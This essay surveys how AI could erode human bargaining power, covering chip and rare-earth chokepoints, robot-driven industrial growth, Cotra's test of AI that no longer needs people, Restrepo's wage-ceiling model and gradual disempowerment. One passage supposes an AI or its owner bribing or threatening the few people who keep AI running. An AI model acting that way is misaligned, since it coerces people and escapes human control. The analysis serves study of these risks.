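In 2020 the United States required chipmakers anywhere in the world to get a licence before using American technology to make chips for Huawei, a Chinese electronics company. Henry Farrell, a political scientist, writes in his newsletter Programmable Mutter that officials did this by expanding an obscure regulation, the Foreign Direct Product Rule, to cover chips made abroad. The chipmaker TSMC relied on American equipment, so it stopped taking Huawei's orders. The restriction did Huawei a lot of damage within a year. Its revenue fell by more than a quarter in 2021, though this was partly because it had sold one of its phone brands. In 2023, about three years after the restriction, Huawei had a partial substitute and released a phone with a fairly advanced processor made in China.

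China also controls a bottleneck. It refines about 90 percent of the world's rare earths, metals used in electric motor magnets and other products. In April 2025 it tightened export controls on several of them after new American tariffs. Within weeks, according to *How to Break China's Minerals Chokehold* (Freymann, 2025), purchasing managers in North America, Europe and East Asia were scrambling for supplies, and there was talk of cutting shifts at a few factories. Elon Musk said the controls were affecting production of Tesla's humanoid robot. The robots that might eventually free AI from human suppliers still depend on Chinese magnets for their motors.

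Washington announced a "framework deal" with China that June. *The Weaponized World Economy*, in Foreign Affairs, treats the deal as the point when the United States began to face the kind of pressure it had long applied to others. When China later extended its controls to goods made abroad, Farrell pointed out that China was closely copying the American rule.

### Why a bottleneck can concentrate power

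Such cases fit a theory that Farrell and Newman (2019) developed from banking and the internet in *Weaponised interdependence*. They argue that global networks tend to become less balanced over time, whereas scholars such as Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye had expected them to develop many centres and become more balanced. A bank that joins a payment network does best to choose the one other banks already use, and its joining makes that network more attractive to the next bank. Most exchanges end up passing through a few hubs, and a bank gains little by leaving unless many others leave with it.

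A government with legal authority over a hub can collect the information that passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect. It can also cut others off from the hub, which they call the chokepoint effect. The United States and its allies could do both with SWIFT, the messaging service that banks use for international transfers. On the internet, American officials could make companies hand over data but had no domestic institutions for ordering them to cut other countries off. The businesses that built these hubs wanted efficiency and profit, and gave governments this power by accident.

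Chipmaking became concentrated for somewhat different reasons. ASML has few competitors because developing an EUV machine is very expensive and takes decades of experience, not because its customers all need to use the same machine. But the effect on power is similar. Hirschman saw that a large country could pressure a small one that relied on its trade, whereas a government that controls a hub can pressure countries that hardly trade with it.

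An AI developer needs ASML, TSMC and the memory makers, and any of them could refuse to supply it. This should spread power, but one government may be able to influence several of these companies and, in practice, decide whom they supply. The United States used its rule on foreign-made chips to stop TSMC from supplying Huawei, and it pressed the Dutch government to keep ASML's EUV machines out of China. If a government with this influence wants its own AI companies to win, it will use it to hold back their foreign competitors while leaving its own companies unrestricted.

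Using control of a bottleneck against others also weakens that control because, in Emerson's terms, the weaker party looks for other suppliers. After 2020, Huawei and its Chinese suppliers had far more reason to develop their own chips, and the rare-earth controls gave other countries a reason to build refineries.

### Whether one company could do it alone

Some people conclude that AGI will come from an ecosystem of firms, and that no single company could control it. They are responding to scenarios such as *AI 2027*, published in 2025, in which the executives of one leading company make nearly all the important decisions until the American government steps in.

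They argue first that an AI company spending more than it earns has to keep raising money, which lets investors ask what it is doing before they pay. It also needs huge amounts of compute. OpenAI tried to rely less on Microsoft by building its own data centres, but then it needed money from SoftBank, servers from Oracle and chips from TSMC.

The company also needs customers, and customers such as hospitals and banks need other firms to adapt the model to their records, rules and habits. Those firms keep some of the profit. Serving customers also takes chips away from research, because every answer from an AI model uses compute, whereas Netflix can show the same film to another million subscribers for very little. Close competitors would prevent a developer from charging an engineer's full salary for an AI that does the engineer's job. In this view, a company's need to earn money slows its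 progress and gives outsiders some influence over it.

This describes AI companies in the mid-2020s well, but a company can need investors without obeying them. When OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, Microsoft's support helped him return within days. People who make the ecosystem argument cite this as proof that outsiders matter. It also shows that an outside partner can protect a chief executive from the board that is supposed to oversee him. Investors and suppliers usually want the company to grow, so they have little reason to use their leverage to restrain it. They also lose much of that leverage once they have handed over the money or delivered the chips.

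Proponents of the argument concede that it fails after superintelligence arrives. One critic thought it might fail sooner, because a breakthrough could come from many existing AI systems running experiments rather than from ever larger data centres. That would reduce the need for new investment, but the systems would still need chips and power.

### From human hands to robot factories

If AI could also do the physical work, its owner might eventually need no outside suppliers. *The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025), a rough research note from the institute Forethought, describes three stages by which this could happen.

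In the first stage, workers wear cameras and microphones, and AI tells them what to do and coordinates their work. Davidson and Hadshar guess that individual workers would produce twice as much, that better-run organizations would triple output, and that people who had lost office jobs would double the manual workforce. Together these would multiply physical output by 12, which they round down to 10. A shorter version of *The Industrial Explosion* estimates that this would take a few years. However, tenfold output would also require roughly ten times as much steel and electricity, which better instructions alone could not provide. Even so, the owner of an AI that could direct the work in a chip factory would no longer need experienced technicians, only people who could follow directions.

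In the second stage, robots build factories that build more robots. Davidson and Hadshar estimate in two ways how long the number of robots would take to double. The first uses American manufacturers, which produced about $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 with $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment, so they needed about two years to produce as much as they owned. AI management might cut that to a year or less. The second uses a humanoid robot that costs $100,000 and does $240,000 worth of work a year, which would pay for itself in five months. Including the need to build new factories raises the estimate to between one and two years, and free AI design and planning lowers it to about one. The most recent doubling of the world's stock of robots took six years.

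Growth should speed up as robots become easier to make. Davidson and Hadshar expect the growth rate to double after every one to five doublings in the number of robots. Suppose it doubles after every three, and the number of robots takes a year to double at first. Going from 100,000 robots to 100 million requires ten doublings. The first three would take three years, the next three 18 months, and the last four less than a year, for a total of about five and a half years. If the first doubling took two years, the total would be almost eleven. The total therefore depends heavily on the first doubling time, for which their note gives inconsistent figures, about a year in most places but "a few years" at the end of one appendix.

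The third stage is nanotechnology, in which microscopic machines assemble almost anything. Davidson and Hadshar think the number of such machines might double in days or weeks, because fruit flies can multiply that fast. This is much more speculative than the other two stages, because the machines would have to make computer chips and fruit flies do not.

### What the industrial tables show

Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, bases his estimate on better data. The American government records what each of 402 industries buys from the others, and what equipment each one owns. If robots and computers replaced all the workers, and industry used everything it made to expand, the tables would show how fast it could reproduce itself. With *g* as the growth rate,

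doubling time = 0.693 / *g*

Binder's central estimate for factories running at the pace of a national emergency is a growth rate of 0.788 a year, or a doubling time of about ten and a half months. If half of output went to consumption, the economy would double every 20 months. He assumes no new technology beyond the AI and robots that replace workers. *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 3*, a later instalment of the same series, suggests a doubling time of four to eight months if production methods also adapt to cheap robot labour.

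An economy could not start at that speed. Today's factories make too many consumer goods and too few machine tools, so Binder expects total production to take several years to double. Electricity generation would take about four years to double, then two more to double again. Robot production might grow from almost nothing to tens of millions of units within a few years.

A country that did this first could quickly overtake the others. If it started with a fifth of the world's output of goods and doubled its own output every year while everyone else's grew by 3 percent, it would make almost two thirds of the world's goods after three years. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill consider whether a leading country could outgrow the rest of the world combined. The leading country would also have a strong reason to use its new factories to replace whatever foreign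 suppliers could still withhold.

Several readers of Binder's series doubted that chipmaking could keep up. Binder replied that chips are a small share of the equipment an automated economy needs, and that starting more factories at once can compensate for long construction times. He added that he had not studied the problem in detail, and that his tables might hide a bottleneck inside a larger industry. This is a serious weakness, because the tables measure inputs by cost, while an EUV machine is hard to replace mainly because only one company knows how to make it. One reader suggested that older kinds of chip, which do not need EUV, would be much easier to mass-produce. TSMC's packaging shows that one difficult step can double every year for a while, but TSMC relied on machines, materials and workers from a much larger economy that was hardly growing.

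Binder's calculation assumes complete automation, so it cannot show when, or whether, robots will be able to do every job. The person who shared Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), on a forum thought Binder's work showed that an industrial explosion was possible but "very little about its likelihood".

Binder answers that a few unautomated tasks would not matter much. If people still had to do one task in 20, workers could move to it from the other 19, and output could grow twentyfold before labour ran short. This is a reasonable answer about growth, but it does not mean that AI would stop depending on people. If the remaining task is repairing power lines, an economy 20 times as large could still stop if the repairers stopped working.

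### When AI could do without people

Cotra's newsletter Planned Obsolescence proposes a stricter test, which she calls self-sufficient AI. AI systems and their machines would pass if they could keep making copies of themselves indefinitely after every human suddenly died. They would have to repair power stations, mine quartz, make wafers, build data centres and solve any new problems. In January 2026 Cotra thought this might be possible within five years and was more likely than not within ten.

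Her test leaves out ownership. AI systems could pass it together while belonging to a dozen companies that still needed one another's chips and power. A single company could also need nothing from anyone outside its control while still employing people who had no choice but to work for it. AI that can survive without people would end human leverage over AI as a whole, but would not by itself put one owner in charge.

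The journalist Timothy B. Lee expects AI to need humans for much longer. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate with Cotra, he put the chance that AI stops needing them within 20 years below 10 percent. His median estimate was 50 years, with a 10 or 20 percent chance that it never happens. He would not be surprised if AI became clever enough within a decade, so he and Cotra disagree mostly about when robots could do the physical work. Human hands sense touch and move with a precision that robots lack, and human bodies heal and can work for decades. A robot that needed a new elbow motor every week would be of little use in a remote mine. Lee also pointed to small delivery robots that had worked well six years earlier but still weren't common, apparently because repairs and thin profits had slowed their spread.

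Cotra thinks robots are limited more by their intelligence than by their bodies. Companies already make thousands of humanoid robots a year, and smarter robots could do more even with clumsy hands. She also thinks a superintelligent system might skip ordinary robots and invent tiny self-copying machines, and she finds it hard to be confident that the chance of this is very low.

They also disagreed about knowledge that nobody has written down. Lee imagined everyone in the semiconductor industry vanishing but leaving the machines and textbooks behind. He thought the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of people in Taiwan know which settings keep a particular machine working. Cotra replied that companies have a strong financial reason to train AI on this knowledge, and that a capable AI could rediscover much of it by trial and error. Her answer is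 convincing for chip factories, where every extra chip is valuable, but weaker for the many obscure suppliers of parts and chemicals, whose work may not be worth automating until everything else has been automated.

### Signs that self-sufficiency is near

Cotra would like someone to count how many people it takes to keep existing AI systems running, from miners to power-station crews, and to track the number over time. She guesses it is tens of millions. If the number fell to a few thousand, an AI or its owner might be able to bribe or threaten enough of them to keep the systems running without anyone else's cooperation.

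Lee would watch humanoid robots, especially their number, cost and ease of repair. He expects companies to prefer cheaper robots bolted to the floor, with a person nearby to carry parts and fix breakdowns. Such a factory might automate 99 percent of the work and still need somebody there. Rapid progress in fixed robots would therefore not change his mind much, but a rapid rise in the number of humanoid robots would. Cotra would count both kinds, along with improvements in robot hands.

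Stronger evidence would be a chip factory that ran for a year without technicians, even for repairs, using parts from other factories that did the same. A second maker of EUV machines, or one owner controlling every step from the mine to the data centre, would signal a shift in power between companies and countries. A strike or an embargo could show how much AI developers still depended on their suppliers. If developers could replace the missing supplies within weeks, those withholding them would have lost most of their leverage.

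## Whether people who still have work still have bargaining power

Workers, like chip suppliers, have bargaining power because their buyers would lose a lot if they stopped. Debates about AI and jobs are mostly about whether people will have work and how well it will pay. But people could have plenty of work, as Noah Smith expects, and even earn more than they do now, yet be unable to defend that income by threatening to stop, because no one depends on them.

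### Work that people or compute can do

Restrepo gives the most exact account of how this could happen. In his model, a society has AGI once it knows how to do every kind of valuable work with some finite amount of compute, including physical work, which computers do by controlling machines. For each kind of work,

amount of work = hours people work + (compute used / α)

where α is the amount of compute that replaces one hour of a person's work. For some tasks α may be so high that using compute would be wasteful. Restrepo assumes that α eventually settles at a fixed value for each task, while the total amount of compute keeps growing.

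He calls work a bottleneck if the economy cannot keep growing without more of it. His examples include producing energy, maintaining infrastructure, science and policing. Other work, such as crafts, hospitality, customer support and perhaps academic economics, is supplementary. People would be sorry to lose these things, but the economy could grow a thousandfold with no more of them than it has now.

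Comparative advantage need not leave any of the bottlenecks to people alone. Suppose AI operates all the power stations and people do all the repairs. As compute grows, AI could operate more and more stations, but people could not do more repairs. Repairs would become so valuable that it would be worth using compute for them too, even if an hour of repair took a thousand times as much compute as an hour of operation. People might go on repairing power stations, but they would no longer be the only ones who could. Restrepo points out that this is consistent with Ricardo's theorem, in which a country much larger than its trading partner may make both goods.

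### The wage ceiling

Suppose the compute that replaces an hour of a bookkeeper's work rents for $3. If bookkeepers charged $4, employers would save $1 an hour by renting compute, and bookkeepers would lose work until they charged $3 or less. If they charged $2, employers who used compute would save $1 an hour by hiring people instead, and would compete for them until the wage reached $3. So as long as people and compute both do bookkeeping,

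wage = α × rental price of a unit of compute

Supplementary work that only people do pays less than it would cost to replace them with AI. If replacing a potter also costs $3 an hour in compute, but another hour of pottery is worth only $2 to customers, automating it isn't worthwhile, so people make all the pots and earn $2 an hour.

The teacher in the earlier example faced the same ceiling. It rises if compute becomes more valuable, but not just because the economy grows.

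### Higher wages and a smaller share

Once compute does some of every job, an hour of human work is worth exactly the compute it saves. If all jobs have the same α, total output is

output = *A* × (compute + α × hours people work)

where *A* is the value that one unit of compute produces. This changes how people and machines combine. Today they make each other more productive, since a lorry is worth more when somebody can drive it. In Restrepo's formula their contributions simply add up.

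Suppose people work 100 hours at $3 an hour while the amount of compute grows.

| Income from compute | Wages | Labour share | Fall in output if half the people stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| $300 | $300 | 50% | 25% |
| $2,700 | $300 | 10% | 5% |
| $29,700 | $300 | 1% | 0.5% |

If the same people earned $2 an hour before AGI, their pay has risen by half, even though their share of income is falling towards zero.

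If half the workers stopped, output would fall by $150 in every row, but that is also what they had been earning, so the owners of compute would have exactly as much as before. A haulage company whose drivers strike today saves their wages but loses everything its lorries would have earned. In Restrepo's economy the owners lose nothing, so by Emerson's rule the workers have no power over them. Restrepo ends his chapter by observing that the economy would collapse if half of us stopped working today, but that with AGI "we would not be missed." The potter has very little more power than these workers, because a customer who lost her could replace her for an extra $1 an hour.

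This seems some way off, going by his figures. He cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁸ calculations a second, and that all the world's computers together could perform about 10²¹. Eight billion brains would then have between 8,000 and 8 million times the capacity of the computers. If computing capacity doubled every year, it would take between 13 and 23 years to catch up, and the labour share could then be at most 50 percent. Ten doublings later, it could be at most 0.1 percent. This could happen much sooner if AI needs less calculation than a brain to do the same work. The estimate for computers also dates from 2023, and companies have built many more chips since.

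### Would workers really earn more?

Restrepo proves that total wages would be at least as high as in an economy without AI. Suppose 100 people could produce $200 of goods without AI, but AGI had pushed their total wages down to $150. Somebody could then hire them all for $160, have them work without AI and keep the other $40. Employers would compete for such profits until total wages rose to at least $200.

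The proof assumes that only compute and human skill are scarce, so it leaves out the competition for land and energy that worries Noah Smith. Restrepo replies that AI would help expand the supply of energy and usable land, and that even if it did not, the combined income from wages, land and other scarce resources would rise. Landowners would benefit from that, but a worker who rents her home could still end up poorer.

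Three economists who discussed the chapter at a conference thought the gains for workers were much less certain (Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian 2025, *Discussion*). Restrepo compares full automation with no automation, but many tasks are already automated. Suppose a translator would earn $20 an hour without computers, earns $30 today because software speeds up her work but cannot finish it, and would earn $25 once AI could do the whole job. Restrepo's theorem guarantees that she will earn at least the $20 she would have earned without automation, but she still earns $5 less than she does today. This can happen in his own model, because she loses the extra pay she earned for being scarce when AI learns the last task that only she could do.

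Thompson and colleagues also doubt that compute can replace everything people do. Sports fans, they argue, want to watch human athletes struggle, which no amount of compute could provide. Restrepo argues that enough compute could make up for a missing human touch, and asks whether anyone would keep a sick child from a far better AI doctor because it was not human. He is more convincing about medicine than about sport. But Thompson and colleagues themselves show that the economy could grow without limit even if AI never learned to do every job, as long as it could do enough of them. Athletes might earn a lot from their fans and still be unable to disrupt the rest of the economy by striking.

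Their other doubts concern timing. Materials such as rare earths might limit growth whatever AI can do. Improvements in chips have also slowed. By one measure, performance per dollar rose by 48 percent a year between 1994 and 2004, but by only 8 percent a year between 2008 and 2013. If replacing an hour of work costs $300 of compute rather than $3, the ceiling on wages is too high to matter to most workers. People would then keep their bargaining power until compute became cheap.

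Restrepo assumes that people earn what their work adds to output. In the discussants' most important objection for bargaining power, Thompson and colleagues warn that the owners of AI companies might gain so much political power that this would no longer be true. In the example, workers get their $3 because employers compete for them. If the owners could change the law to stop workers from moving between employers, the owners could pay them less than $3, and the workers could do little about it.

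### Institutions that need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that companies serve people partly because they need workers and customers, and governments do so partly because they need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Voting and consumer choice also give people influence, but both work better when ignoring people would hurt the institution. If AI takes over the work, people could lose their influence gradually, without any AI system seizing power or anyone planning it.

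A government that relies on income tax has a reason to educate its people and keep them healthy, because they then earn more. It also has a reason to avoid provoking a general strike. A government that got nearly all its revenue from a few AI companies would have much less reason to do either. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states that live on oil revenue, whose rulers can often afford to ignore the public. Rulers also need people to enforce their orders, and some have fallen because soldiers refused to fire on a crowd, a risk that automated security forces would remove.

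Oil does not always have this effect. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that strong institutions can survive even as a government comes to depend less on taxpayers. But Norway still needs its citizens to run its schools, hospitals and army, so it is only a partial test.

The government could make up for low wages by taxing the owners of AI and sharing out the money, but Kulveit and colleagues point out that this makes people more dependent on the government. A worker who loses her job can look for another employer, while someone who lives on a state payment usually has only one government to turn to. And if AI companies use their wealth to influence politics, the government may become less willing to tax them when people most need the money.

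*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI while people gradually lose power. This is a real weakness, because a slow loss gives people time to notice and respond while governments and employers still need them. But they might use that time badly, since each step can look harmless or even profitable. For example, a company can automate its accounts department to save money this year without anyone there having to decide whether office workers in general should keep their bargaining power.

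### The people who run large organizations

Some jobs matter more than others for keeping power in check. In *An Economic Perspective on the Potential Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*, Myerson (2026) divides workers by whether they could work from home during the covid-19 pandemic. "Networkers" could, because their jobs consisted of receiving information, applying what they knew and sending instructions or advice to others. "Caretakers" had to go out to look after people, places or things. Myerson thinks AI could in principle replace any networker, because computers can learn from records of what experts did when given the same information.

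Myerson contrasts this with nineteenth-century technology. Motors replaced muscles, but electrical communication made human brains more useful by letting people manage work far away. Large organizations then needed many educated people, and Myerson thinks the growth of this middle class may have helped democracy spread. AI might reverse the process by making it cheaper to run a large organization without so many educated people. He expects organizations to become larger and fewer people to direct them.

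Employers may also prefer AI, apart from how well it works, because an accountant they train can use her new skills to demand higher pay or get a job elsewhere, and an AI system can't do either. People who expect less reward for their skills may then spend less on education. Myerson suggests taxing AI to subsidize education.

Caretakers could keep their bargaining power for much longer, at least until robots can do their work. They could still strike, and some have rarely had more leverage. *A Yale economist says AGI won't automate most jobs* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that construction workers on American data centres earn about $81,800 a year, roughly 32 percent more than those on other sites, and that some electricians earn $260,000. In Restrepo's model, workers earn such premiums while AI cannot yet do their tasks, and the premiums fall suddenly once it can.

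But a strike by electricians can't do everything networkers can. An official who sees an illegal order can refuse to carry it out, leak it or warn a colleague, while an electrician would probably never see the order. However, police officers and soldiers are also caretakers in Myerson's sense, so a government that had automated all its offices would still need their obedience. His argument is strongest for abuses that take place on paper, such as rigging a contract or losing an opponent's permit.

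### Are people more like horses or more like partners?

The economics writer Maxwell Tabarrok thinks arguments of this kind exaggerate how easily AI could replace people. Engines were almost perfect substitutes for horses, which could not learn to use them. He argues that AI is far from a perfect substitute for people, who can use it to become more productive. He adds that people also own AI and will spend some of what they gain on things that other people make.

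He points out that machines have taken over nearly everything workers did in 1800, but workers have received 50 to 60 percent of income for at least two centuries. He gives several reasons. Automation makes goods cheaper, so people have more to spend on other things. The printing press replaced scribes but created far more work for authors. Higher returns also encourage investors to build more machines, which makes the remaining workers more productive. New technology also creates new tasks, some of which people do better than machines. Even the arrival of millions of cleverer competitors need not make a worker poorer. Most unskilled workers faced this over the past three centuries as cities and trade grew, and their incomes rose.

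Those competitors, however, also had to pay for food and housing, and they took twenty years to grow up, so employers could not quickly add another million workers when wages rose. The creation of new tasks has also slowed. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that new tasks for people roughly kept pace with automated ones between 1947 and 1987, but appeared only about half as fast as automation removed existing tasks over the next thirty years.

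Critics have told Tabarrok that his case depends on doubts about how capable and cheap AI will become, which seems right. If people stay better than AI at some important tasks, they will keep both their income and some bargaining power. Otherwise, most of his historical evidence comes from a different situation. One of his defenders pointed out that the best chess players still make a living although programs beat them easily, but these players have little bargaining power because a strike would inconvenience only chess fans. Tabarrok concedes that nothing guarantees higher wages.

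### A smaller share of a larger economy

In a paper for Anthropic's research institute, Korinek and colleagues calculate how much AI might change American incomes by 2030. They don't assign probabilities to their three scenarios, none of which includes rapid progress in robotics. In the most extreme scenario, AI affects about half of today's office and professional work.

| In 2030, compared with an economy without AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
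|---|---|---|---|
| GDP | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Labour share (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Total labour income | +0.6% | +1.4% | +0.5% |
| Total capital income | +3.1% | +18.9% | +81.4% |
| Wages in office and professional jobs | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Wages in other jobs | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |

In the extreme scenario, workers as a group earn about as much as they would have without AI, because their share of income falls from roughly 60 percent to 45 percent but the economy is 32 percent larger. Nearly all the growth goes to the owners of capital. For every dollar workers earn, owners would receive $1.21 instead of 67 cents, and they could spend some of it on lobbying or buying newspapers. The paper leaves out politics, so it does not consider what owners would do with the money.

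These workers would have much more bargaining power than those in Restrepo's long run. Korinek and colleagues assume that an economy with a lot of one kind of work still needs the others, so cheap office work makes builders and nurses more valuable. Office workers' pay and employment would both fall, leaving 17.9 percent of them unemployed.

The results depend heavily on how easily the economy can add capital, which includes chips. If capital is hard to add, the average wage in the extreme scenario is 9.2 percent lower than without AI. If investors can supply as much capital as anyone wants at the usual return, the average wage is 30.1 percent higher. This seems to contradict Noah Smith, who expects scarce compute to protect workers. The two views are compatible because extra compute makes people cheaper to replace at tasks AI can do but more valuable at tasks it cannot do. More compute therefore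 helps workers as a group as long as enough tasks remain that AI cannot do.

Compensating office and professional workers for their lost income in the extreme scenario would cost about 9 percent of GDP. Korinek and colleagues say that no government has made transfers on this scale in response to technological change. In *AI, Redistribution, and the Size of the Pie* (2026), the economist Alex Tabarrok thinks they are too pessimistic. Over ten years, much of the adjustment could happen as accountants retire and young people train as nurses instead. Governments could also shift taxes from wages to consumption. At a labour share of 45 percent, workers would pay about 45 cents of each dollar of tax shifted and gain the other 55.

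He adds that governments have paid out large sums before. American unemployment benefits reached about 2.5 percent of GDP in 2020, and when Britain abolished slavery it paid compensation of roughly 5 percent of GDP. But Britain paid the slaveowners, who had political influence, and gave nothing to the people they had enslaved. The British example shows that a government can afford to compensate people for an economic change, but it gives little reason to expect the money to go to those with the least power.

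### What the figures showed in late 2026

American workers were already receiving an unusually small share of income. In the second quarter of 2026 they received 52.8 percent of output in the business sector outside farming, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*. Even the first estimate, 52.9 percent, was the lowest since the series began in 1947, according to Nordqvist's *U.S. businesses produced more per hour* (2026). On a broader measure, pay and benefits fell to 49.6 percent of national income in the third quarter, and 2026 is on course to be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026).

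Maxwell Tabarrok attributes earlier falls in the labour share to statistics that missed benefits such as health insurance. The latest figure includes benefits, so that cannot explain it. Korinek and colleagues measure the labour share differently and start from 60 percent, so 49.6 percent does not mean that the United States is most of the way to the extreme scenario.

Pay was still rising, at least before inflation. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) reports that output per hour grew at an annualized rate of 3.6 percent while labour costs per unit of output fell at a rate of 0.7 percent. This implies that hourly pay and benefits grew at a rate of about 2.9 percent. One quarter's productivity figure can mislead, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* puts productivity growth over the whole year at only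 2.1 percent.

Restrepo, like Korinek and colleagues, would expect AI to raise pay while shrinking labour's share of income, but other causes could do the same. The American labour share had been falling for decades before language models existed. Korinek and colleagues describe AI's effects on the labour market so far as "relatively muted", which could mean either that AI will change little or that the large changes have barely begun.

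The labour share is also a poor measure of bargaining power. It can fall because workers have become easier to replace, or because an employer has bought better machines that still need the same workers. In the second case, a strike would cost the employer more than before, since more valuable machines would stand idle. A more direct test would compare how much companies lose when different groups of workers strike, and how those losses change as the companies adopt AI.

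### Votes, ownership and law

Many people already have no work to withhold. Pensioners cannot strike, yet governments in rich democracies pay them large sums, partly because they vote. This is the best evidence that votes can replace economic bargaining power. But these countries still need most of their other citizens to work, and those citizens have reason to support pensions because they have parents and expect to grow old themselves. Nobody has seen whether elections would protect a whole population whose work the government did not need.

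AI might make voters more powerful in other ways. In *AI and democracy*, Page (2026) imagines citizens using AI agents to check whether a politician's claims are true and consistent with earlier statements, which now takes time and expertise. He also warns that the state could use AI to watch everyone for signs of dissent. Better-informed voters can choose better politicians, but they still need somebody to make a losing government leave. Until now, that has depended partly on soldiers, police officers and officials, who can refuse to obey the government.

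Ownership could replace wages more directly. Restrepo suggests treating compute as a public resource, like land, and sharing the income from it. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic lists basic income, national investment funds and shares in companies as possible responses to very high unemployment, though it says it is less certain about the right answers in that case. Ownership today is very uneven. Lichtenberg reports that Larry Fink, who runs the investment company BlackRock, has warned that 40 percent of Americans have no meaningful stake in the financial markets.

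People can receive income from compute without controlling it. In the last row of the earlier table, compute earns $29,700 for every 100 hours people work. If a public fund owned a third of the compute and paid out the proceeds, people would get $9,900 on top of their $300 in wages. But if the fund's shares carried no votes, the companies would still decide what the compute did and whom it served. If the fund owned the data centres outright, it could refuse to rent them to a company that broke the law, a power much like that of workers who can strike. But the fund's managers would hold that power, and everyone else would have it only if they could replace the managers. Giving each person a small amount of compute would avoid putting one manager in charge, but a lone owner who withheld hers would be as easy to replace as a single bookkeeper, so the owners would have to organize, as workers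 do in a union.

Law can protect people who have nothing to withhold. A child can own property that no adult may take, even though she could not defend it herself. Courts could likewise uphold a right to a share of AI income, or stop a government from building a police force that obeys one person. But judges rely on other people to carry out their rulings. Erik Brynjolfsson warned in the journal *Daedalus* in 2022 that workers whom machines can replace lose economic and political bargaining power and come to depend on those who control the technology.

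People are in the best position to demand votes, ownership and legal rights while others still need their work. A union that expects AI to replace its members in ten years could ask for voting shares now instead of a pay rise. The shares would still be worth something after the jobs had gone, whereas the company could break a promise of future payments once it no longer feared a strike. But the shares would keep their value only if the government continued to enforce property rights for people it no longer needed.
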